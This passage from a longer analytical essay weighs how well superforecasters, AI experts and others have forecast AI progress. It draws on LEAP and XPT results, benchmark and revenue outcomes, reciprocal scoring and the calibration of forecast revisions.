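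*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent panel, LEAP, made up of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters recruited through Good Judgment, and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants answer five or six questions roughly every month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy. The superforecasters appear to work harder despite the lower pay. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert.

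LEAP's technical experts are 76 computer scientists and 76 people from the AI industry. The other 187 experts are economists or work on AI policy. The difference in background seems to matter less than one might expect, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the groups, few of them statistically significant.

The four questions below depend on measurements or events. Some other LEAP questions depend on what the panelists will say in a future survey. These are easy to misread, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrects its original description of the answers to one of them. Where the institute reports only that superforecasters and experts answered similarly, the table gives the experts' median.

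| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath | Similar to experts: 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 41% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
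| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially helps to | Similar to experts: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Solved in September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished maths problems that typically take specialists hours or days. The panelists' forecast for the end of 2025 was reasonable. The typical expert gave about a 25% chance to a score above 41%, and the actual score was just under 41%. Their longer-range forecasts were much worse. For 2030, the typical expert gave about a 25% chance to a score above 93%, and AI passed that level more than four years early. This is worrying for AGI dates because an error about the speed of progress that hardly shows after six months can grow to several years at longer range.

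The second question in the table uses a measure from METR, which estimates how long skilled people need for the software tasks an AI system can complete. When the institute put the question to its panel on 20 April 2026, the record for tasks completed with 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, so about four-fifths of the progress superforecasters expected by the end of the year had already happened. Todd, who had forecast six hours, thought in October that his forecast was on track.

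On this question, though, superforecasters predicted slightly faster progress than experts or the public. Their median was 3.5 hours, compared with 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with the same reliability. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

Larsen doubted that superforecasts of AI revenue would have been good. At least one now exists, and it was too low. Todd reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (what they would earn in a year at their current rate) passed the superforecasters' year-end figure at least five months early. But almost everyone has underestimated AI revenue. Even in the *AI 2027* scenario, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of only $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

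### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous maths problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts that LEAP's panelists made in August and September 2025, when people had solved only one of the seven. About a year later, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

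The panel's median probabilities were close to those implied by a simple base rate. One solution in 25 years is about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of another solution after September 2025 would be 9% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 47% by the end of 2040. The panel's medians were 10%, 20% and 60%. The match may be a coincidence, but many panelists with low forecasts pointed to how rarely anyone had solved one of these problems. Panelists with high forecasts mostly ignored the base rate or argued that AI had fundamentally changed the situation.

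Superforecasters did well in geopolitics by starting from base rates, but that approach failed here because the past cases involved mathematicians working without capable AI. A base rate for AGI would have the same weakness.

Some of the low forecasts had more to do with the prize rules than with AI's abilities. The rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award, and many panelists thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible whatever AI could do. Their low probabilities are not evidence that they underestimated the technology.

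Several panelists with high forecasts had relied on a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. His timing was nearly right, but a different company solved it first.

LEAP's resolved forecasts are clearly evidence against relying on superforecasters' sense of how fast AI improves, but they are hardly any evidence for relying on LEAP's experts instead. If both groups gave an event the same probability, the outcome cannot favour either. The questions that could show which group forecasts better are still open. For example, superforecasters expect driverless cars to provide 2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 8% in 2030, while experts expect 7% and 20%. Superforecasters are more optimistic than experts about drugs discovered by AI. Their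 median forecast is that these will account for 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

A median can also obscure more accurate forecasts. LEAP's median forecasts were low for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the test's hard problems by 2030. According to Todd, AI had reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025. Even these superforecasters may have expected progress to be too slow, but their forecasts were well above the superforecasters' median.

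### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

In Todd's ranking of forecasters, superforecasters and the general public most underestimated AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

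Todd's ranking of superforecasters below experts fits the XPT better than it fits LEAP. Experts were clearly more accurate on the XPT's AI questions. On LEAP's questions about FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize, the two groups were about equally accurate, and superforecasters were slightly closer on METR's measure. The ranking of company leaders is less certain than the others. They rarely give probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them, and it's easy to find a rule that fits their predictions once the outcomes are known. Still, Goldman's advice to be suspicious of people with a financial interest would have led a layperson to discount the group that did best.

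AI researchers as a whole have not obviously done better than superforecasters. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Nine months later, LEAP's superforecasters thought AI would probably solve one, or help to, by 2040. The superforecasters had an easier question, because it counted help, and had seen more progress, but someone who had deferred to the researchers would still have been further from the truth.

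One of the misses that Todd lists may be less of a miss than it looks. Most forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. If this is LEAP's question about working hours, the panelists saw a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, which the researchers behind that estimate later revised to about 4.1%. In that case, the panelists overestimated growth, predicting that AI use would double when it grew by about 40%, and their forecast was too low because the starting figure was too low.

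Todd also made five formal forecasts as a LEAP panelist. By Todd's own scoring, they were better than most but erred in the same direction. Three were within Todd's stated range, and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. For example, Todd gave a 7% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, slightly lower than the panel's median.

Todd blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd didn't know whether it would stay fast or return to the older, slower trend, so the forecasts often fell between the two. Todd also expected the same amount of progress to add the same number of points to a test score. If it instead roughly doubles a low score, a system that has gone from 2% to 4% is likely to go from 10% to 20% with a similar effort, not from 10% to 12%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the forecasts became more accurate.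 A careful generalist could also learn to avoid these mistakes. But expecting a sudden change to fade is often a good habit in ordinary forecasting, so superforecasters may find it hard to give up.

### The 2025 AI forecasting survey

Some people did forecast AI progress well. The newsletter AI Digest ran a survey about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, mostly recruiting its 421 respondents through its own mailing list and social media. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results:

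| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
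| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, and respondents were too optimistic about software problems. The respondents were not a sample of superforecasters, although a few had strong forecasting records. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but those who expected this later scored at least as well.

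The survey's respondents and LEAP's panel both predicted the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. The survey's respondents predicted 40%. LEAP's experts answered months later and predicted 31%, and superforecasters gave answers similar to the experts'. The actual score was 40.7%. It seems that people who follow AI closely anticipated progress that most of LEAP's panel did not.

But the survey's respondents were also lucky. Forecasts made before OpenAI announced its model o3 were much too low, and those made afterwards were slightly too high, so the errors partly cancelled in the median. OpenAI had reported a score of about 25% for o3, whereas the best score in Epoch AI's own tests was 18.7%. LEAP's panelists forecast less accurately even though they started from a record of 19%, which was a fairer figure.

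The respondents did much worse on revenue, even though most of them were enthusiasts. This was partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion used an estimate for OpenAI from August 2024. The companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling even the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For revenue, only 58% of those ranges did.

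They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI notes that an earlier study found superforecasters and biology experts had badly underestimated how much AI could help people with biological work. Forecasters who had predicted benchmarks well were still surprised by what AI did in the world.

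### The case for the defence

All of the superforecasters' clear failures were about particular tests, and an AI can score highly on a test without being AGI. Epoch AI points out that even RE-Bench, which METR designed to measure AI's ability to do AI research, mostly contains tidy tasks with quick feedback. Real research involves huge amounts of existing code and many tasks at once. LEAP's definition of AGI is much further from a test because it covers whole occupations. A forecaster could expect AI to get top marks on every exam by 2027 and still reasonably expect that kind of AGI to take another 20 years.

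How far this excuses the superforecasters depends on why their benchmark forecasts were low. In LEAP's survey, many panelists with low forecasts for the Millennium Prize thought that current language models could not do creative mathematics and that progress would require entirely new designs. Anyone whose late AGI date rests on the same belief should now move it earlier. But an AI system that solves Navier–Stokes is much weaker evidence against a late date based on how slowly companies reorganise their work.

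Superforecasters and most other forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. This is the best evidence in superforecasters' favour, because some definitions of AGI and transformative AI are about the economy. However, it's easy to predict no large change over a year or two. The XPT's no-change rule would give the same forecast, and it scores well every year until the change comes. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which might be an early sign of economic effects.

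Another part of the defence is that the experts were also wrong. The XPT's experts gave Olympiad gold only an 8.6% chance, and FrontierMath surprised LEAP's experts as much as it surprised the superforecasters. Switching from superforecasters to experts therefore corrects only part of the error. A reader could instead move the superforecasters' forecasts earlier, but nobody knows by how much, because their errors ranged from slight on revenue to several years on FrontierMath.

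Superforecasters have also raised their estimates of AI's importance. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. A 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and an 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

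In 2026, superforecasters gave a median AGI date of 2047. They had already seen AI beat the XPT forecasts and win Olympiad gold, so their date at least partly reflects those results. A reader who marks the 2026 forecasts down for them risks penalising the superforecasters twice. The Navier–Stokes solution and the 94% on FrontierMath came months later, so the reader can still count them in full.

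## Indirect tests of AGI forecasts that cannot yet be scored

The settled questions about benchmarks, revenue and maths prizes concern steps towards AGI, so we cannot use them to judge directly whether 2047 is a good forecast of its arrival. Researchers have therefore looked for present-day evidence that might separate good long-range forecasts from bad ones. Their most developed idea is to score people on how well they predict one another's forecasts.

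### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two groups that cannot communicate, and asks both groups the same question. Each person's prize shrinks with the squared distance between their answer and the other group's median. If the other group's median date for AGI were 2047, someone who answered 2050 would have a penalty of 9 and someone who answered 2060 a penalty of 169.

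The hope is that people will work out the true answer because they expect the other group to do the same. The paper tests this on an invented case in which Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Once all three give the same answer, whichever it is, nobody has a reason to switch alone, because that would lose them the prize. To rule out the low-effort answers, the paper assumes that Anna always does the serious modelling, that Bob and Charlie know somebody does, and that the prize is worth the effort. It also assumes that people who do the modelling expect everyone else who does it to reach the same answer. Under these assumptions, Bob and Charlie have to do the modelling too in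 order to win.

The last assumption looks doubtful for AGI, since XPT participants argued for months and remained far apart. The reasoning also requires only that hard-working people converge on 500 million, not that the number is correct.

A small model in the same paper makes this clearer. Let *θ* be the true answer, *f* a person's forecast and *f̄* the average of everyone's forecasts. The person's payoff is

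−*α*(*f* − *θ*)² − *π*(*f* − *f̄*)² − the cost of effort,

where *α* is how much the person cares about the truth and *π* is the size of the prize for matching others. The best forecast is an average of the person's estimates of *θ* and *f̄*, weighted by *α* and *π*. Each person's research produces a noisy estimate of *θ* that is right on average, and more effort reduces the noise. With nothing else to go on, the person's own estimate is also the best guess of what others will say, so reporting it is the best strategy.

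Now suppose the research isn't right on average. The true date is 2035, but everyone has read the same history of failed AI predictions, which makes each estimate 15 years too late. They will still report what they find, both groups will have medians near 2050, and everyone will score well. A bigger prize would buy more effort and bring the answers closer together, but still around 2050. Even a forecaster who had noticed the mistake would earn most by answering 2050.

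Karger and colleagues recognise this last problem, and reply that assuming bias in others is a poor strategy when those others have strong records. That is reasonable for forecasts of next month's oil price, but applying it to AGI assumes that forecasting skill transfers to AGI questions, which is what the test was supposed to check.

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another team's forecast, can still give them a reason to use private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read the article should use it. But the other team has almost no chance of learning what someone at an AI company knows from seeing an unreleased model. That person would score better by ignoring this knowledge, although it may be the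 best evidence anyone has.

### Results on questions with known answers

Reciprocal scoring worked well on short-term questions. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public to estimate ten quantities, such as COVID cases and share prices, that could be checked on 30 June. They told participants, at random, that prizes would depend on accuracy, on closeness to a superforecaster panel's estimates (reciprocal scoring), or on a lottery. On the main measure, the median errors in the accuracy and reciprocal-scoring groups were 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations below the lottery group's average error, compared with 0.34 for the lottery group's own median. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy scoring (p = 0.03).

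This result may not carry over to AGI, even apart from the short horizon. The study's 17 superforecasters were competing for their own accuracy prizes on events that would resolve within weeks, so people who tried to match them were predicting forecasts that would soon be scored against real outcomes. If two groups predict each other's AGI dates, neither group's forecasts can be scored that way yet.

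In a second study, on a harder subject, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many Americans would die of COVID that year and the next, and how far 13 policies would reduce the number. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. But they were much too optimistic about the pandemic. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when about 379,000 people died, and 110,212 for 2021, when about 317,000 had died by the end of September. The actual toll for 2020 was within the range they thought plausible, near their 75th percentile, and other projections were similar to theirs.

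Seven of the 19 forecasters who answered a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs. The difference was small, about 15% on average.

### Reciprocal scores in the XPT

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030, including those on which superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The tournament improved on the original design by asking participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Someone who expected AGI in 2035 could say so and still predict that most people would answer 2060. However, the prize rewarded the prediction about other people, so nobody earned anything directly for being right about 2050.

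According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people who were better at predicting others gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. This held among both superforecasters and experts. The differences were large for AI, where "catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| Median probability by 2100 | All superforecasters | Best-scoring fifth of superforecasters | All AI experts | Best-scoring fifth of AI experts |
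|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The institute thinks it plausible that forecasters with good reciprocal scores are more accurate, in which case the low estimates deserve more weight. It admits that nobody has established this link for long-range forecasts. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts also included only five people.

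Some people may predict the crowd's views well because their own views are near the middle and they assume, as people tend to, that others think roughly as they do. In their paper on the XPT, Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, which fits this explanation. They suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and that the prospect of embarrassing feedback mattered less for distant dates.

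Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. The institute suggests that superforecasters may know one another, since they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. Because people can do well on this test by knowing their friends' opinions, a good score shouldn't add much to anyone's trust in their AGI dates.

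The method is still useful because it gives people a reason to work on questions that would otherwise carry no reward, which was enough to improve accuracy in the 2021 experiment. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such measures would be well worthwhile even if the gains were modest and confined to planning one to five years ahead. Most of the probability in the AGI forecasts, however, is for later years.

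### Letting a panel decide

LEAP's AGI question has a related weakness because a vote of the panel will settle it. A superforecaster who answers 2047 might expect AGI to arrive in 2044 and the panel to take three years to recognise it, or might expect the panel to be too easily impressed and AGI to arrive after 2047. Readers see only the answer, so they cannot tell which arrival date the superforecaster expects.

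A panel vote is still much better than having two groups predict each other's forecasts. The panel will vote after seeing the systems, and LEAP's definition gives it things to check, such as cost and performance in each occupation. Panelists in 2047 could share a mistake about whether a system meets the definition, but that would be a smaller error than a shared mistake about the next twenty years of research. A more practical worry is that the panel may not exist by then, since the institute has committed to only about three years of surveys.

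Such answers can easily mislead, as an earlier LEAP question shows. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each description as the best match. It then reported the experts' average answer for "rapid" as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a share of votes is not a probability.

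Two hypothetical panelists could both expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. The first gives it a 25% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 4% if it doesn't, which averages to 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%. The second is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway.

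The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report and announcement. In the corrected wording, the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The correction could not fix the answers of panelists who had misread the question. One superforecaster on the panel said in a forum comment that he had misread it, and others probably did too.

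The spring 2026 AGI question avoids this problem because the 80% that panelists gave is a probability, although it is the probability of a vote.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

If the most accurate forecasters on resolved questions all expected AGI late, while the least accurate expected it soon, that would be some reason to expect it late, even before anyone could score the dates. The XPT's organisers hoped to find such patterns by comparing people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their long-range forecasts.

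The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides only limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to believe.

These were estimates of risk, not of AGI dates, and the two are less closely connected than they sound. The superforecasters' median probability was 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 74.8% for AGI by 2100. If only AGI could cause such an extinction, that implies a risk of about 0.5% once AGI exists. The AI experts' medians were 3% and 87%, which imply a risk of about 3.4%. The experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times higher than the superforecasters', but their probability of AGI by 2100 was only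 1.16 times higher. Dividing medians is inexact, but nearly all of the disagreement was about how dangerous AGI would be. Even if forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to their views on danger, it could still be related to their views on dates.

The lack of an observed correlation is also weak evidence that skill and long-run views are unrelated. Scores on 38 questions contain a lot of luck, which makes real correlations look smaller. If the true correlation is 0.2 and skill accounts for 40% of the variation in scores, the expected observed correlation is 0.2 × √0.4, or about 0.13. With 169 people, anything below about 0.15 could easily be chance, so the tournament would probably not have detected it.

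A correlation can also miss a pattern. If the most accurate people all put a risk near 1%, while the least accurate split evenly between much lower and much higher figures, the correlation could be zero even though the more accurate people gave more sensible forecasts. The 38 questions also mixed AI with hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Given the benchmark misses, a comparison using only the AI questions might well favour people who expected more from AI.

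In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), how well someone had forecast the near future indicated almost nothing about what they expected by 2100, let alone whether they were right. This removes one argument for deferring to superforecasters on AGI, which is that the people with the best records have a distinctive view of the long-run future that everyone else should adopt. It doesn't show that superforecasters are wrong about AGI.

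### The direction of revisions

How forecasters revise their forecasts is also evidence of their calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster should not expect their probability for an event to rise or fall on average. If they expect it to be higher next year, they already have a reason to raise it today.

For example, a forecaster who gives AGI by 2050 a 20% chance might think there is a 25% chance that this year's progress will raise that forecast to 50%, and a 75% chance that it will fall to 10%. The average is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, which matches the current forecast, so the forecaster is consistent. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the average would be 30%, and the forecaster should already say 30%. A consistent forecaster can still expect a small fall to be more likely than a large rise, as long as the difference in size offsets the difference in probability.

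The rule holds for probabilities and averages but not strictly for median dates, which naturally drift later. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, if it hasn't already, should move their median one year later for every year that passes without it. This drift makes a move to earlier dates more striking. But the move can look bigger than it is when measured by the remaining wait. Hadshar quotes an XPT team which noted in 2022 that surveyed AI researchers' expected wait for human-level AI had shrunk by about eight years since 2016. Six of those years had simply passed, and the expected date had moved only from 2061 to 2059.

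The same team reported a larger shift: Metaculus's date for AGI had moved 15 years earlier in the preceding months. If Metaculus's forecasters had fully reacted to the news, that shift was no reason to expect another, but if they were still catching up, a forecaster could have chosen an even earlier date immediately.

Superforecasters have since raised their probability of AGI by mid-century as well, from about 20% in 2022 to about 40% in 2026. A calibrated forecaster's probability should rise from 20% to 40% at most half the time. If it rose more often, and the event then happened in 40% of those cases, the event would happen more than 20% of the time overall, so the original 20% would have been too low. The superforecasters' rise is therefore only weak evidence of poor calibration. A rise from 1% to 10% would be stronger evidence, since by the same reasoning it should happen at most one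 time in ten.

LEAP has the cleanest data because it asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20. Each person's figure is an average weighted by their own probabilities, so it shouldn't drift predictably. The superforecasters' most common choice also changed, from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century.

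The panel's revisions don't establish that superforecasters keep underestimating AI and should already have gone higher, because everyone on the panel lived through the same nine months. If AI improved more than expected in that time, 264 perfectly calibrated people would all have raised their forecasts, and after a disappointing year they would all have lowered them. Their revisions are therefore closer to one observation than to 264. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point. If those percentages describe the 264, about 40 people moved up and 29 moved down by that much, a difference that chance could easily produce.

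To show a bias, the forecasts would have to keep moving in the same direction over separate periods. If up and down were equally likely each time, five moves in a row in the same direction would happen by chance one time in 16. LEAP has only one interval so far. The superforecasters' larger rise could mean that they had started too low, or that they paid more attention to the news.

One older episode is weak evidence that they had been slow to respond to news. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the institute asked a few XPT forecasters again in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and that most had not changed their minds. Between summer 2022 and summer 2023, Metaculus's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%. Forecasters who resist news and accept it later make predictable revisions. But the institute asked only a few people, and Metaculus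 forecasters may have overreacted.

This evidence alone justifies moving superforecasters' dates only slightly earlier. The benchmark misses are a better reason to move them earlier, and probably caused some of the same revisions.

### Questions due by 2030

Some of the XPT's AI questions will resolve in 2030. A yes on the Bostrom question would be strong evidence against the superforecasters, but it would come too late to help anyone decide whether to defer to them on when AGI will arrive.

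If AGI has not arrived by 2030, the two groups' later forecasts would hardly change. The superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2050 would fall from 20.5% to (20.5 − 1)/99, or 19.7%, and the AI experts' from 46% to (46 − 9)/91, or 40.7%. The two groups would still be about 20 points apart, and superforecasters could not fairly claim that the absence of AGI by 2030 had proved them right.

The four-part checklist may be more useful, because a system could pass it without being AGI in any economic sense. The superforecasters' 90% interval began in 2035 and the AI experts' in 2029. A system that passed in 2030 would be five years earlier than the superforecasters' interval but within the experts'. That would be good evidence that the superforecasters had been too confident in a late date. A failure to pass by 2030 would be harder to interpret, because a single system has to meet all four conditions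 and somebody has to test it publicly. Companies may have little reason to show that their best model can learn a 1984 Atari game.

Other XPT questions concern the economy, including the share of people in rich countries who are in the labour force and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. These matter if AGI is seen as a substitute for workers. If labour force participation fell sharply, even after researchers allowed for ageing and recessions, that would suggest AI was replacing people faster than almost any superforecaster expected. Little change would fit a late AGI date, but also an early one if companies adopt new technology slowly.

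LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks should resolve sooner. Reaching eight hours from the May 2026 record of 3.1 hours would take about 1.4 more doublings. If AI gets there only in 2028, the superforecasters' median, each doubling will have taken at least 14 months. If it gets there only in 2030, the experts' median, each will have taken more than two and a half years. If it gets there in 2027, both medians will have been too late, but the superforecasters' will have been closer. That would count in the superforecasters' favour, whereas in the XPT the experts were closer on AI. Nearer-term milestones like this, which RAND also favours in its 2026 report, give quicker answers but are further from AGI itself.

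The 2030 results will also let the institute repeat its comparison of accuracy and long-run views, this time using forecasts made about eight years ahead. If the most accurate forecasters over that period gave similar AGI dates, those dates will deserve more weight than any one-year record could justify. The comparison will need care because only a handful of the questions concern AI, and one unexpected development in language models could determine the answers to several of them at once, as happened with the benchmarks.

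## Superforecasters' reasoning about AI and the role of technical knowledge

Many superforecasters have written down their reasoning about AI, so readers can judge it without waiting until 2030. That reasoning bears on two of the objections to deferring to them: that AGI has no precedent, and that forecasting it takes technical knowledge.

### From past cases to a forecast

Superforecasters usually begin with a reference class, work out how often the event happened in it, and then adjust for whatever is unusual about the present case. One tournament question asked whether Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. To illustrate with invented numbers, if Italian prime ministers had left office about once every two years, a forecaster four months before the deadline would start with a chance of roughly 4% each month, or 15% over the four months. The forecaster then reads that members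 of parliament are deserting the governing coalition, and thinks such news is four times as likely when a prime minister is about to fall as when he isn't. This raises the odds from 0.18:1 to about 0.7:1, a probability of 41%.

Another forecaster might start with leaders caught in a debt crisis and find that 30% of them fell within four months. The desertions would be less informative here, because many leaders in that class had lost supporters too. If the news only doubles the odds, this forecaster ends up at 46%. One starting point was twice as high as the other, but the final forecasts are only five points apart. (Berlusconi resigned in November.)

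The XPT participants could also use the historical record to forecast natural plagues. Astral Codex Ten estimates from past centuries that the chance of a severe plague by 2100 is about 20%. Experts put it at 8% and superforecasters at 4%, and both figures seem reasonable given how much medicine has improved. The serious disagreements were about events that had never happened, such as engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes.

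### Rival precedents for AGI

The most obvious precedent for AGI is AI's own history of disappointment. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT and worried about AI more than most, thinks that anyone who follows AI through headlines would see 75 years of hype, with AI always about 30 years away. A forecaster could treat each of those years as a failed trial and apply Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. If every possible annual chance seemed equally likely at the start, then after *n* years without the event, the chance of seeing it in the next *m* years is

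*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

If each year without AGI counts as a failure, with 75 failures by 2022, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 27% chance of AGI by 2050 (28/104) and 51% by 2100 (78/154). The XPT superforecasters gave 20.5% and 74.8% on the Bostrom question, so they can't have been just counting failures. The rule also puts the chance of AGI too high, since it would have given even odds of success in the first year.

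A forecaster can also look at the same history by counting predictions instead of years. Many people wrongly predicted that human-level AI was close, which is a reason to distrust people who say it now but isn't much evidence that AGI is far away. McCluskey thought that by 2022 people had gone from overrating AI to underrating it, but conceded that industries rarely switch so quickly.

Other technologies suggest slow change. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-month debate in which AI-risk sceptics argued that inventions take longer to finish and spread than enthusiasts expect. One of their examples was driverless cars, because the last few difficult situations took so long to master. Sceptics in the XPT also cited the internet, which affected economic growth less than people had predicted. General-purpose technologies like the internet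 and electricity are a sensible reference class for when AI will replace most workers, but they are much less relevant to the XPT's four-part checklist, which doesn't depend on adoption.

Trends in computing suggest much earlier dates for AGI, but forecasters can't derive a date from them without knowing how much computing AGI needs, which nobody knows. One worried participant in the debate wrote that AI's efficiency was improving tenfold every two years and that rising spending added another factor of ten, for a combined hundredfold increase every two years.

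Extrapolating AI's abilities directly is no easier. McCluskey's impression was that the most general AI system could replace under 1% of human thinking in about 2012 and around 10% in 2022, and that growth was faster than linear. McCluskey admits failing to turn this impression into solid evidence. If the earlier figure was exactly 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 100% in 2122, while tenfold growth per decade reaches it in 2032, 90 years earlier.

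The worried side in the debate preferred a biological precedent. When humans arrived on a continent, many of its large mammals died out, so the arrival of something more intelligent than us looks dangerous. Larsen likewise compares AI to a new species. This precedent may be the right reference class for what happens after AGI, but it doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive, since someone who accepts it could still expect AGI in 2090.

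A good forecaster would probably use several of these reference classes without relying too much on any one, a habit that tournaments reward. In politics, forecasters also learn from resolved questions which kinds of precedent predict well. Nobody has had that feedback for AGI, so how a superforecaster weights the classes is closer to an educated guess.

### Vivid stories

The best defence of base rates is that they protect people from being persuaded by a compelling story. Detail makes a scenario easier to imagine, and so more convincing, although every added detail makes it less likely. If a story about how AGI arrives requires five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has only a 33% chance. Sceptics in the debate compared some AI scenarios to the fear of mass computer failures in the year 2000. Several cited the number of steps between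 today's AI and human extinction as one of their strongest arguments.

This kind of multiplication can also go wrong, because people often forget that later steps become likelier once the earlier ones have happened. If the first step has an 80% chance and the other four have 95% each, the story's probability is 65%, not the 33% it would be if every step had an 80% chance. AGI could also arrive by a route that the story leaves out. One worried participant pointed out that the same argument applies to humanity's survival, which may also need many things to go right. A late AGI date similarly requires every earlier attempt to build AGI to fail.

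### Reviews of Carlsmith's report

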